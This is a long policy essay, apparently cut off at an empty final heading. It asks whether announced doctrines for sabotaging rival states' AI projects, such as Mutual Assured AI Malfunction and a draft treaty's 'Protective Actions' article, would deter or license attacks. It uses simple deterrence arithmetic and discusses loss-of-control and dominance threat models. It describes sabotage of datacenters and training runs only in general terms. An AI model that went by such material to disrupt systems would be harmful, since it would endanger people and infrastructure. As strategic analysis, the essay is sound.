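# Would announced legal doctrines for sabotaging AI projects deter attacks or license them?

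## What it would mean to announce when a rival's AI project would be disabled

A government that believes a foreign AI project endangers it can try to wreck the project by hacking its computers or bombing the buildings that house them. In a declared doctrine, a state publicly announces in advance when and on what legal grounds it would do so. The idea took shape in 2025, when a group of strategists proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of the most powerful AI, then published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose Article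 XII is the most explicit legal text for such action. Supporters expect published conditions to restrain both developers and the states that might attack them. Critics expect the conditions to give attackers an excuse, and others would prefer governments to stay silent or vague.

### Why a state might fear a rival's project

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government might fear a rival's attempt to build it because a state that alone had such a system might gain weapons, intelligence and economic output that nobody else could match. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers by MAIM's defenders to their critics, suggests that a bid for complete power could even get round nuclear deterrence, which works only while the other side's missiles would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Jacob Stokes questions the premise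 in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that a state with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

A government might also fear loss of control, in which a rival's developers build a system they can neither direct nor shut down and the harm spreads to other countries.

These fears have different consequences for a doctrine. If a rival becomes very good at keeping its systems obedient, a government worried about loss of control has somewhat less reason for alarm, but a government worried about dominance has more, since a would-be hegemon needs a superintelligence that obeys it. A runaway system is equally dangerous whichever state builds it, so a government that promises to stop such projects abroad while running one at home has to explain why its own is exempt.

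Both fears apply to an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous research and development. This is the main trigger for sabotage under MAIM. A recursion might turn a small lead into one that rivals can't overcome, and it removes the people who would have noticed something going wrong.

### Why datacenters are exposed

The threat would not be credible if the projects were hard to hit. Developers train the largest models on very large numbers of specialised chips, housed together because they must exchange data constantly during training. In its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judges that a datacenter with the computing power of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, is hard to hide because of its size and power draw. It judges that intelligence services could probably locate one a tenth as large.

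Datacenters are also not hard to damage once found. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*, Jason Rathje, a former director of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, concluded from the bombing that one strike can cripple a government or a weapons system that relies on a single datacenter. Military customers also put a datacenter's other customers at greater risk. Defense.info, a defence-analysis site, notes that commercial work becomes a liability when it shares a site with military work. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the industry in the United States lacks the "critical infrastructure" designation that triggers federal coordination on security.

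Bombing is a crude way to disable an AI project. An intruder might instead corrupt a training run or interfere with the cooling so that the operators could not tell the attack from a fault. Neither method necessarily ends the project, because a trained model is a file, and a developer who has kept a copy elsewhere loses only chips and time.

The proposed treaty would deliberately increase this exposure. Under Article V, every state would gather its AI chip clusters into declared and monitored facilities, partly so that other states could disable them more easily if the owner cheated. A state that agreed to this would want assurance, meaning a credible promise that nobody will attack a state that stays behind the line. Without it, the chip register would show a rival what to attack.

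### The six parts of a declared doctrine

States can sabotage each other's AI projects without announcing anything. An announcement adds conditions, and a complete one has six parts: a trigger (the act that would bring a response), a standard of evidence (how sure the state must be that the act has occurred), the means it would use, a legal ground, an end point at which the action stops, and some form of review. The trigger and the means together make up a red line. If the state also puts its means in order, from spying through cyber sabotage to bombing, it has published an escalation ladder.

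An invented declaration can fit all six into two sentences:

> If State A has credible evidence that a foreign project has begun fully autonomous AI research, it will disable that project by necessary and proportionate means, including force, under its right of self-defence. It will stop once the threat has ended, and will then report its action to the United Nations Security Council.

This sounds fairly precise. But State A could tighten or loosen every part of it without changing the general drift.

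| Part | Wording in the declaration | A tighter wording | A looser wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "has begun fully autonomous AI research" | is training a new model on more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, with no person approving the experiments | "seeks a destabilising advantage in AI" |
| Evidence | "credible evidence" | findings that two named neutral states have examined and confirmed | "reason to believe" |
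| Means | "necessary and proportionate means, including force" | cyber operations against the datacenter in question, and force only after a public warning and a fixed delay | "all available means" |
| Legal ground | "its right of self-defence" | self-defence against an armed attack that is under way or imminent | "its right to protect its vital interests" |
| End point | "once the threat has ended" | when the training run has stopped | no end point |
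| Review | a report to the Security Council afterwards | publication of the evidence within seven days, and a hearing before an agreed panel | no review |

Discussion of red lines tends to focus on the trigger, but how much a doctrine permits depends on its loosest part. Suppose State A adopts the tight trigger in the table but keeps "reason to believe" as its standard of evidence. It has then promised to act only against a very specific kind of training run, while reserving the right to act whenever it suspects one. A rival with no such run under way cannot rely on the promise, because its protection depends on what State A believes.

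The end point may matter as much. A training run can stop on a particular day, but a "threat" might never end, since the engineers would still know what they knew before the strike and could buy more chips. Under the looser reading, State A could cite the same declaration to strike again every few months, even though it seemed to set a condition for a single operation.

Drawing the doctrine narrowly also weakens it as a threat, most visibly in its legal justification. If State A claims a right to act only against an armed attack that is under way or imminent, a research project will hardly ever meet that condition, and the declaration will threaten almost nobody. To make the threat effective, the drafter has to broaden the justification or argue that certain research amounts to an attack.

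### Threats, entitlements and the word "pre-emptive"

In its declaration, State A makes a policy threat by saying that it would act. The words "in exercise of its right of self-defence" add a legal claim that it would be entitled to do so. The threat is a prediction of State A's own conduct, so a rival need only judge whether State A has the capability and the nerve to carry it out. State A could also make the legal claim alone, without promising ever to use the right.

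A legal right belongs to every state in the same position, so State A cannot claim a right to disable AI projects at foreign laboratories without conceding it to foreign governments that have the same worry about State A's laboratories. A threat involves no such concession, because it belongs only to the state that makes it.

MAIM's proponents have presented sabotage both as a threat and as a right. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United States "must make clear" its stance on a rival's destabilising project, which is the language of threat. In the AI Frontiers reply, they claimed a right, writing that the critics' charge of coercion "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that sabotage can be a "proportionate and justifiable" answer to a bid for total power.

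A government that starts by threatening to disable a rival's AI project has a reason to also claim a legal right to do so. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use, while Article 51 preserves an exception for self-defence against armed attack. A bare public threat to bomb a datacenter is therefore open to legal challenge before any attack takes place, and the obvious reply is to claim self-defence.

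Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that the state using it believes to be imminent, while preventive force is used against a danger that is not yet imminent. Destroying bombers while their crews are fuelling them for a raid is pre-emptive, but destroying a reactor because it might yield a weapon in five years is preventive. Most of what a declared doctrine contemplates is preventive by this test, because a training run can lead to an attack only after the developer has finished the model, found a use for it and decided to use it. Yet the TIME article uses the phrase "preemptive sabotage", and the drafters of Article XII use the same adjective for action that is preventive on these definitions. Pre-emption is easier to defend than prevention because it rests on the claim that an attack is about to happen. A writer who uses the word for a distant danger borrows that claim without having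 to show that it is true.

### Whom a doctrine might deter, and whom it might license

A declared doctrine might deter either of two parties. One is the developer who might cross the doctrine's line, in practice both the laboratory and the government behind it. The other is any state that might strike, including the one that issued the doctrine. A developer holds back if it expects to lose the project by crossing the line and to keep it by not crossing, so it needs assurance as well as a threat. A would-be attacker holds back, if it does, because published limits make a strike outside them harder to defend to allies, courts and its own officials.

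An announced justification could instead have a licensing effect, making the state that announced it, or states that copy it, more likely to strike. For the announcing state, the mechanism is mostly internal. Officials who favour an attack no longer have to find a legal reason in the middle of a crisis, because lawyers approved one beforehand, and a leader who has drawn a line in public looks weak if nothing happens when a rival crosses it. Other states can copy the justification without being in a crisis. For example, State B might be on bad terms with a neighbour that is building a large datacenter for ordinary purposes. State B could adopt State A's two sentences word for word, but with poorer intelligence and fewer scruples about what counts as credible.

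The same doctrine can do both things at once, as a little arithmetic makes plain. For one pair of rivals, the chance of an attack over some period is

P(attack) = P(cross) × P(strike | cross) + P(not cross) × P(strike | not cross),

where "cross" means that the developer crosses the line. Take some invented figures. Without a doctrine the developer crosses with probability 0.5, and the rival then strikes with probability 0.2; if the developer does not cross, there is still a 0.02 chance of a strike on a false alarm. The total is 0.11. Now suppose that a declaration cuts the chance of crossing to 0.3 but, by committing its author, doubles the chance of a strike on a crossing to 0.4. The total rises to about 0.13. The developer was deterred, quite substantially, and attacks became likelier anyway. On these figures the chance of crossing would have to fall below about 0.24 before the doctrine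 reduced the risk of attack, and copying by states like State B would add further risk for each pair of rivals it reached.

Whether that would be a bad tradeoff depends on which catastrophe one fears more. Someone who thinks crossing the line could lead to an AI system that nobody controls may gladly accept a slightly higher risk of attack for a much lower risk of crossing, but someone who thinks a war between nuclear powers is the more likely catastrophe will not.

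### Where governments stand

These ideas are still only proposals from researchers and think tanks. The CNAS report of August 2026, for example, urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have adopted a declared doctrine, judging by press coverage and the policy literature, though these would not reveal a classified plan.

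American officials are working on other things. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the AI strategy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 puts speed of adoption first. Defense.info reports that Congress has directed the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to assess adversaries' AI. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add a permanent analytical cell to monitor it. As described, neither body's mandate includes disabling foreign projects, though a state that meant to enforce a red line would first need a body like these to monitor them.

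*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, comes closest in the American security literature to calling for a public doctrine, but it focuses on deterring theft of American models and attacks on American AI infrastructure. It describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a "significant gap", and the responses it mentions are sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It also recommends a detailed, largely classified internal policy and a short public posture that is deliberately less specific. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, argue that the country should invest in resilience without trying to change the pace of AI progress.

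The bluntest Chinese statement comes from Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of the state-run *Global Times* who does not speak for the government. In September 2026 he wrote that China should treat a strike on its datacenters as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets that include the American mainland, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Hu presented this as a way to prevent such a war by making its consequences clear. He also draws a red line, but around the datacenters rather than the research inside them.

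The United States and China have so far agreed only on ways to communicate. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders would continue the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month, and that one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

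The word "superintelligence" could already be misunderstood. The White House text of the September agreement uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI", as the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. If Washington announced that it would disable any foreign project pursuing superintelligence, the threat, read in the administration's own vocabulary, would cover every kind of AI, including a hospital's scheduling software.

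## The case that announced conditions would restrain both sides

Supporters of an announced doctrine would see confusion like that over "superintelligence" as a reason to spell out the threat. They think rival governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and that the temptation is less dangerous when both sides know in advance what would trigger an attack, how it might escalate and when it should stop. The two texts that take this view furthest are MAIM, a strategy with almost no law in it, and Article XII of the draft treaty, which would turn a similar threat into a conditional legal permission.

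### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a government has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before completion, whether it expects the rival to use the system to dominate others or to lose control of it. A rival that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so should not begin one.

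It isn't obvious whether MAIM is a forecast or a piece of advice, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* found the paper unclear on the point. A defender of MAIM conceded this in the comments under their article, and answered that it is both, since states can already cripple any AI project that needs vast, centralised computing power and should work to preserve that ability. Whether publishing a doctrine is a good idea depends partly on the answer. If governments would make these threats anyway, announcing conditions can only make the threats more orderly, but otherwise the announcement creates a new threat. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a probability of about 70% to the forecast's first premise, roughly that China will come to see an American superintelligence as a decisive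 threat. The forecast also depends on later premises, such as that China would then resort to sabotage, so its overall probability can be no higher than that.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters to broader hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. They want each side's readiness to climb this ladder to be common knowledge, meaning that each government knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. A threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Common knowledge also helps after an attack has begun. A government that finds an intruder in its datacenter has to decide quickly whether it faces a limited move against one training run or the start of a war. If the two sides have already discussed the ladder, it has some reason to settle on the milder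 reading. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the low rungs give the target a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether mild measures work before it tries harsh ones.

In the best case, no state escalates at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a version in which the threat of sabotage alone leads states to police their own developers and avoid provocative projects. For this to be stable, according to the paper, each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and have the means to disrupt it.

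Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want the projects to stay exposed. They advise states to build their largest datacenters far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders. That makes the physical rungs of the ladder less horrifying and so more credible as threats. They also want states to avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Frelinger and Mueller disagree and call for resilience, and their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI industry.

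The ladder also relies on transparency. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, so that nobody has to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone. Abecassis finds this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can detect only through inspections. In their AI Frontiers reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja describe a slower process. They argue that governments won't rush into verification without a strong reason, and that living under mutual threat gives them one. Governments can begin with the espionage they already conduct, then add checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspection of datacenters.

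MAIM's name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence that its defenders now play down. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes back after it has been attacked, so the threat depends on having weapons that survive the first strike and knowing who launched it. Under MAIM, a state strikes first, against an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this requires no surviving arsenal, and that it can work even if the saboteur can't be identified, because fear of sabotage from any source can deter a developer. They liken it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is fair, but it has an implication they do not dwell on. Nuclear deterrence succeeds only if nobody carries out the threat, whereas a state that follows MAIM expects to use at least the milder forms of sabotage from time to time. Somebody will have to apply the conditions to real cases,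 so their wording matters more than it would in a doctrine meant never to be used.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say little about that wording. Their paper explains why a government would want to sabotage a rival's project but hardly discusses whether it would be allowed to. Hendrycks and Khoja made the self-defence claim in the later reply, where they also predicted that norms would catch up, remarking that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 too.

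### What Article XII permits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains legal text governing the attacks it permits. It calls them "Protective Actions" and covers them in the nine paragraphs of Article XII.

Paragraph 1 gives the legal ground. The parties recognise that the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten them all, invoke the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and add that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would dispute that reading of Article 51, but the signatories would have settled the question among themselves by accepting it in advance.

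Paragraph 2 lets any single party act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's core articles. Those articles cover training runs, chip clusters, chip production and research. The evidence standard is the same loose one used in State A's invented declaration. Paragraph 2 allows action when a forbidden activity is imminent, whereas pre-emption is usually understood to require an imminent attack.

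The limits in the core articles are low. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as many. The words "aimed at" should keep an ordinary run over the limit from justifying a strike, but someone would have to judge what the run was aimed at.

The treaty allows Protective Actions against non-signatories and against signatories that have withdrawn. Under Article XV, a signatory that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

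Under the same paragraph, a Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and a party should use one only as a last resort, after measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A party need not try those measures first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because paragraph 1 justifies the whole article by the speed of the threat, a government in a hurry could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

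Paragraph 3 lists the means by type, from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. Paragraph 4 requires the attacker to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves the attacker to weigh that harm against the mission. Paragraph 5 is much firmer. It rules out using an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims, and it prohibits permanent occupation outright. These limits probably would restrain an attacker, because other governments can see whether a state has annexed territory, and a state that used an attack for such aims would visibly forfeit the article's protection.

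Under paragraph 6 the acting state must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, sets out the conditions on which it will stop, and commits it to stopping then. If it announced that it would stop when a particular training run ended and then kept going, any foreign ministry could cite the statement in objecting. The requirement is weak on timing because the state publishes "at initiation or as soon as security permits", and an intelligence service that has covertly corrupted a training run will seldom think that security permits. MAIM's lower rungs are covert, so Article XII would either bring such sabotage into the open or leave most of it outside the safeguards.

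Under Paragraph 7, an action must stop without delay when the coalition of member states certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or lost the chips or other assets in question, or when the acting state itself determines that the threat has abated. Any one of these events is enough, which reduces the risk of letting the attacker judge, because the acting state can't cite its own opinion to carry on after the coalition has certified that the danger is over. But inspectors might need weeks to confirm that a bombed project is dead, and until the coalition certifies it, the attacker decides whether to continue. A state that had struck on bad evidence could also close the episode by announcing that the threat had abated when there had never been one.

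### The promise not to hit back

Paragraph 8 would change the behaviour of governments most. The parties agree not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, as aggression or as a justification for force, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This binds both the state that is attacked and its friends, if they have signed. A state outside the treaty remains free to retaliate.

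The drafters deliberately make striking less dangerous for the attacker. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the state that made it, and Wildeford and Delaney raise this objection to MAIM. They point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Given that possibility, a Chinese leader might rather risk American domination than sabotage an American datacenter. Among signatories, the promise not to retaliate would remove that obstacle.

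It would also remove a reason for care. Suppose a government believes with probability p that a rival has crossed the line, and that stopping a real crossing is worth B to it. The operation costs C, and the government expects reprisals that cost R. It strikes when

pB > C + R.

With the invented values B = 10, C = 2 and R = 4, the government strikes only if it is more than 60% sure that the target is a violator. Paragraph 8 sets R to zero, which lowers that threshold to 20%. The government then becomes more willing to attack both real violators and states that have done nothing.

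Paragraph 9 is meant to correct this. The treaty's Executive Council reviews every Protective Action, and if it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the remedies in Article XI, which are serious. It can impose extra monitoring on the offender, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take Protective Actions against it. In the same arithmetic, let F be the penalty a government expects if it strikes a state that had not crossed. The government now strikes when pB − (1 − p)F > C, and to raise the required confidence back to 60%, F would have to be 10, equal to the benefit of stopping a real crossing.

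Whether a reckless attacker would expect a penalty of that size depends on who it is. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and it decides on challenge inspections and amendments by consensus. Article XII contains no voting rule for reviews. If reviews also require consensus, either of the two states most able to carry out a strike could block a finding against itself, and the review would mainly restrain smaller powers.

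The review also comes after the event. Article XI has a faster procedure for suspicions, under which a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters hope this is quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but nothing obliges them to.

The drafters acknowledge in their notes that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit, and that theirs could have too. They give two reasons for writing it out. First, the threat of Protective Actions is central to making the agreement work, and it works better if everyone understands the incentives. Second, explicit text gives them a place for safeguards against misuse, including a fuller account of when an action is acceptable. Both reasons rest on an assumption they state elsewhere, that no agreement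 can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. If so, the alternative to Article XII is a strike with no statement, no list of excluded aims and no review, and even loose conditions are an improvement. The assumption is probably right about a state that feels its survival is at stake, but it is more doubtful about one that is merely worried and might have been deterred by the prospect of reprisals.

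### When a threat keeps a developer behind the line

The other party that a doctrine has to restrain is the developer. Suppose that the developer gains G if it crosses the line and nobody stops it, and loses L if a rival strikes. Let q1 be the chance of a strike after crossing and q0 the chance of a strike on a developer that stays behind the line. Staying behind it in peace counts as zero. The developer crosses when

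(1 − q1)G − q1L > −q0L,

which is the same as

q1 < (G + q0L) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the rival has to reach. With G = 10 and L = 20, and no risk to a developer that behaves, the threshold is 10/30, or about 0.33, so a one-in-three chance of a strike is enough to hold the developer back. If q0 is 0.2 instead, because the rival has poor intelligence or is too quick to strike, the threshold rises to 14/30, or about 0.47. The developer has less to lose by crossing, since it might be attacked anyway, and the rival has to become considerably more reliable at catching real violations to make up for its mistakes. If a strike is equally likely whether or not the developer crosses, the L terms cancel and the developer always crosses, however much damage a strike would do.

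Both kinds of error are realistic. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes them as missing the signs of an advance that leads to dominance, which lowers q1, and mistaking normal activity for a threat, which raises q0. The remedies in the two doctrines are best understood as ways to reduce these errors. Inspections can reduce both, because the same visit can expose a violator or clear an innocent state. Under the draft treaty, a party must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, and it may face up to 20 such inspections a year. States that accept monitoring may keep owning and using AI chips, and the drafters count the freedom to do so without a "protective response" from others as a reason to join. This assurance works by pushing q0 towards zero.

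An announced ladder does less for q0 than its supporters imply, because it does not correct a rival's mistaken belief. Outsiders must also be able to recognise the line, and whether they can is disputed.

Zero is too high a value for staying behind the line if the developer expects its rival to cross. Abecassis stresses that a government that expects to be dominated by whoever gets there first may think it has little to lose. If holding back carries a 0.2 chance of a loss of 50 and crossing removes that danger, the threshold for deterrence rises from 0.33 to 0.67 with G = 10, L = 20 and q0 = 0. The threat therefore has to apply to both sides. If the United States applied a doctrine to China while its own laboratories raced ahead, Chinese leaders would still fear domination and so be harder to deter. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that if the threat does hold on both sides, each government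 will hold back its own projects as well as its rival's.

Critics also doubt that q1 could be high enough in practice. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are much easier to disrupt, because the datacenters are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Some of this disagreement is about the goal of an attack. Mazarr is thinking of a rival's whole AI industry. A government that wanted only to interrupt one intelligence recursion would have far fewer targets, but it would have to attack again when the developer resumed.

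### If sabotage costs no more than stopping

If L is zero, the threshold becomes G/G, or 1, and crossing is worthwhile at any q1 below 1. A developer that expected a strike with 95% probability would still try, because it would have a 5% chance of gaining something and would lose nothing if struck.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that this is the actual situation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that appeared within days of the MAIM paper. They wrote that halting an AI programme has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state ends up without the programme either way. A state has no reason to give up its programme if the only threatened punishment is losing it.

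Abecassis goes further and doubts that sabotage would end the programme at all. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects carried on more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise do not have to pay for the chips. But if a strike only delays the developer, so that it still gains, say, half of G, then with L = 0 crossing is worthwhile even when a strike is certain. To deter the developer at all, the rival would have to inflict an extra loss of at least half of G.

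Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM does not have to stop a determined rival to be useful. Each intervention shows the rival how uneasy others are and how much further they might go. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, even if nobody ever attacks. If it fortifies its project and refuses all talks, other governments learn what it intends and can "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist through all this.

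The best part of their reply is that MAIM ties sabotage to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a developer can avoid sabotage and keep its programme by choosing safer methods. The critics at RAND assume that staying behind the line leaves a developer with nothing, which is true only if the line forbids everything. Suppose instead that a developer that stays behind it still gets 8, from ordinary AI research with people in charge, against 10 for crossing. With L = 0 and q0 = 0, crossing pays only when 10(1 − q1) > 8, so a strike probability of 0.2 is enough to deter a developer that has a lawful programme to lose.

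This answer depends on crossing the line being only slightly better than staying behind it, but the case for MAIM rests on the belief that crossing would be enormously better. If an intelligence recursion would give its owner dominance over every other state, G might be 100 against the same 8, and the strike probability needed for deterrence would rise to 0.92. The closer Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are to being right about this advantage, the less a threat to the project alone will deter anyone from pursuing it. The draft treaty has the same problem to a greater degree, because it would permit much less. A state that stayed behind its line could keep running existing AI services and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but could not train a more capable general model.

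The remaining option is to raise L. Under the treaty, a violator could also face sanctions and lose its chips. Under MAIM, the extra loss would come from the top of the escalation ladder, where the threat extends to targets other than AI. Abecassis calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an act fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave the actor worse off even if the act succeeds. Strategists generally consider punishment more dangerous. If the threats stopped at datacenters, they might not deter a state that wanted superintelligence badly enough. Extending them further would commit the state making them to threatening a general war over a research project.

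Mazarr tries to avoid the difficulty by disputing G. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a scientific result and a usable advantage, so that no single crossing would give anyone control over everyone else. He therefore proposes the reverse of MAIM, with the United States and China each formally committing not to attack the other's AI progress. This is also an announced doctrine, and if he is right it is attractive because it aims at a q0 of zero and gives up little by leaving crossings unpunished. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. If he is wrong about the small steps, both states would have given up the threat of attack when one of them had the most to gain by crossing.

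## The case that an announced legal reason would make attacks easier

Mazarr's two pledges would ask both governments to give up the option of attack, whereas a declared doctrine keeps it open. Critics fear that publishing a legal reason for attacking will make it easier for a government to attack, even if it hoped never to use that reason.

### A lawful kind of attack

Ian Hurd, a political scientist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Permissive Power of the Ban on War* (2017) that the UN Charter's ban on force is also a source of permission. Because the Charter outlaws every war except defensive ones, governments can present a war as lawful by calling it self-defence, and they nearly always do. Over the decades they have stretched the term to cover much of what they wanted to do. If Hurd is right, the ban has done more to change the reasons governments give for fighting than to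 stop them fighting.

A government that wants to bomb a foreign datacenter currently has to show what the project is doing and argue that this kind of research justifies force. The legal argument is harder to win because states have never agreed that a training run resembles an armed attack. A declared doctrine would settle that argument in advance, leaving only the facts, which an intelligence service usually supplies in secret. Officials who oppose the strike would lose their most convenient objection, because once the government has published its legal approval, its lawyers can no longer refuse to approve an attack without disputing the intelligence.

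Categories of lawful target also tend to grow. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) argues that commercial datacenters supporting military AI may in some circumstances count as military objectives under the separate rules on how states may fight once a war has begun. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026, the Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Intercept (2026) describes the strikes as the first deliberate attack on private datacenters in military history. Ten days later, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, an Iranian news agency was calling big technology companies' datacenters and other property across the region "enemy technology infrastructure", which extended the claim from particular sites to an industry. Iran was already at war and retaliating, so it would probably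 have struck without a legal category to cite. The episode is better evidence that such a category can widen quickly than that it can start a conflict.

### Preparations that begin before the crisis

A government with a standing reason to attack can prepare long before a target exists. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, gives an idea of what that preparation might involve. Stokes uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, and the report assumes that it is imminent or already exists.

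The report calls for Washington to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project. It also calls for diplomatic channels with Beijing, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes discusses preventive strikes on Chinese datacenters as one possible intervention. He describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site.

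At an online event on 3 September, a week after publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks the next day, and the story spread under headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The coverage largely left out the recommendation for an exercise.

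The remark about intelligence could describe two approaches. Agencies might decide in advance what evidence would justify a strike, setting a test that a proposal could fail. Or they might start with a strike in mind and collect only the evidence that supports it. A declared doctrine makes the second approach more likely because it specifies the finding that would permit an attack. Analysts then have a reason to look for that finding, while nobody has the job of proving that a particular datacenter is harmless.

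The same goes for target lists. Planners have to choose buildings and power supplies, match weapons to them and keep the list up to date. A president with two days to decide may then have a finished plan for a strike but only a few pages of ideas for a negotiation.

Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that this happens anyway. In AI Frontiers they wrote that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that preparing to disrupt its technology is part of a cyber command's job even when little is at stake. Stokes's proposals support their view, since they were made without any declared doctrine. So a published reason would probably add little to the preparation of cyberattacks, but it might add more to the theft of secrets and to bombing. Stokes also said that the American government had for decades not organised itself to steal technological secrets, according to 中华网's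 *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese web portal. Agencies that have neglected a task for that long need a mandate and a budget to resume it, and a doctrine is a good argument for both. Plans for bombing would also need the help of allies who own the airfields.

### The commitment trap

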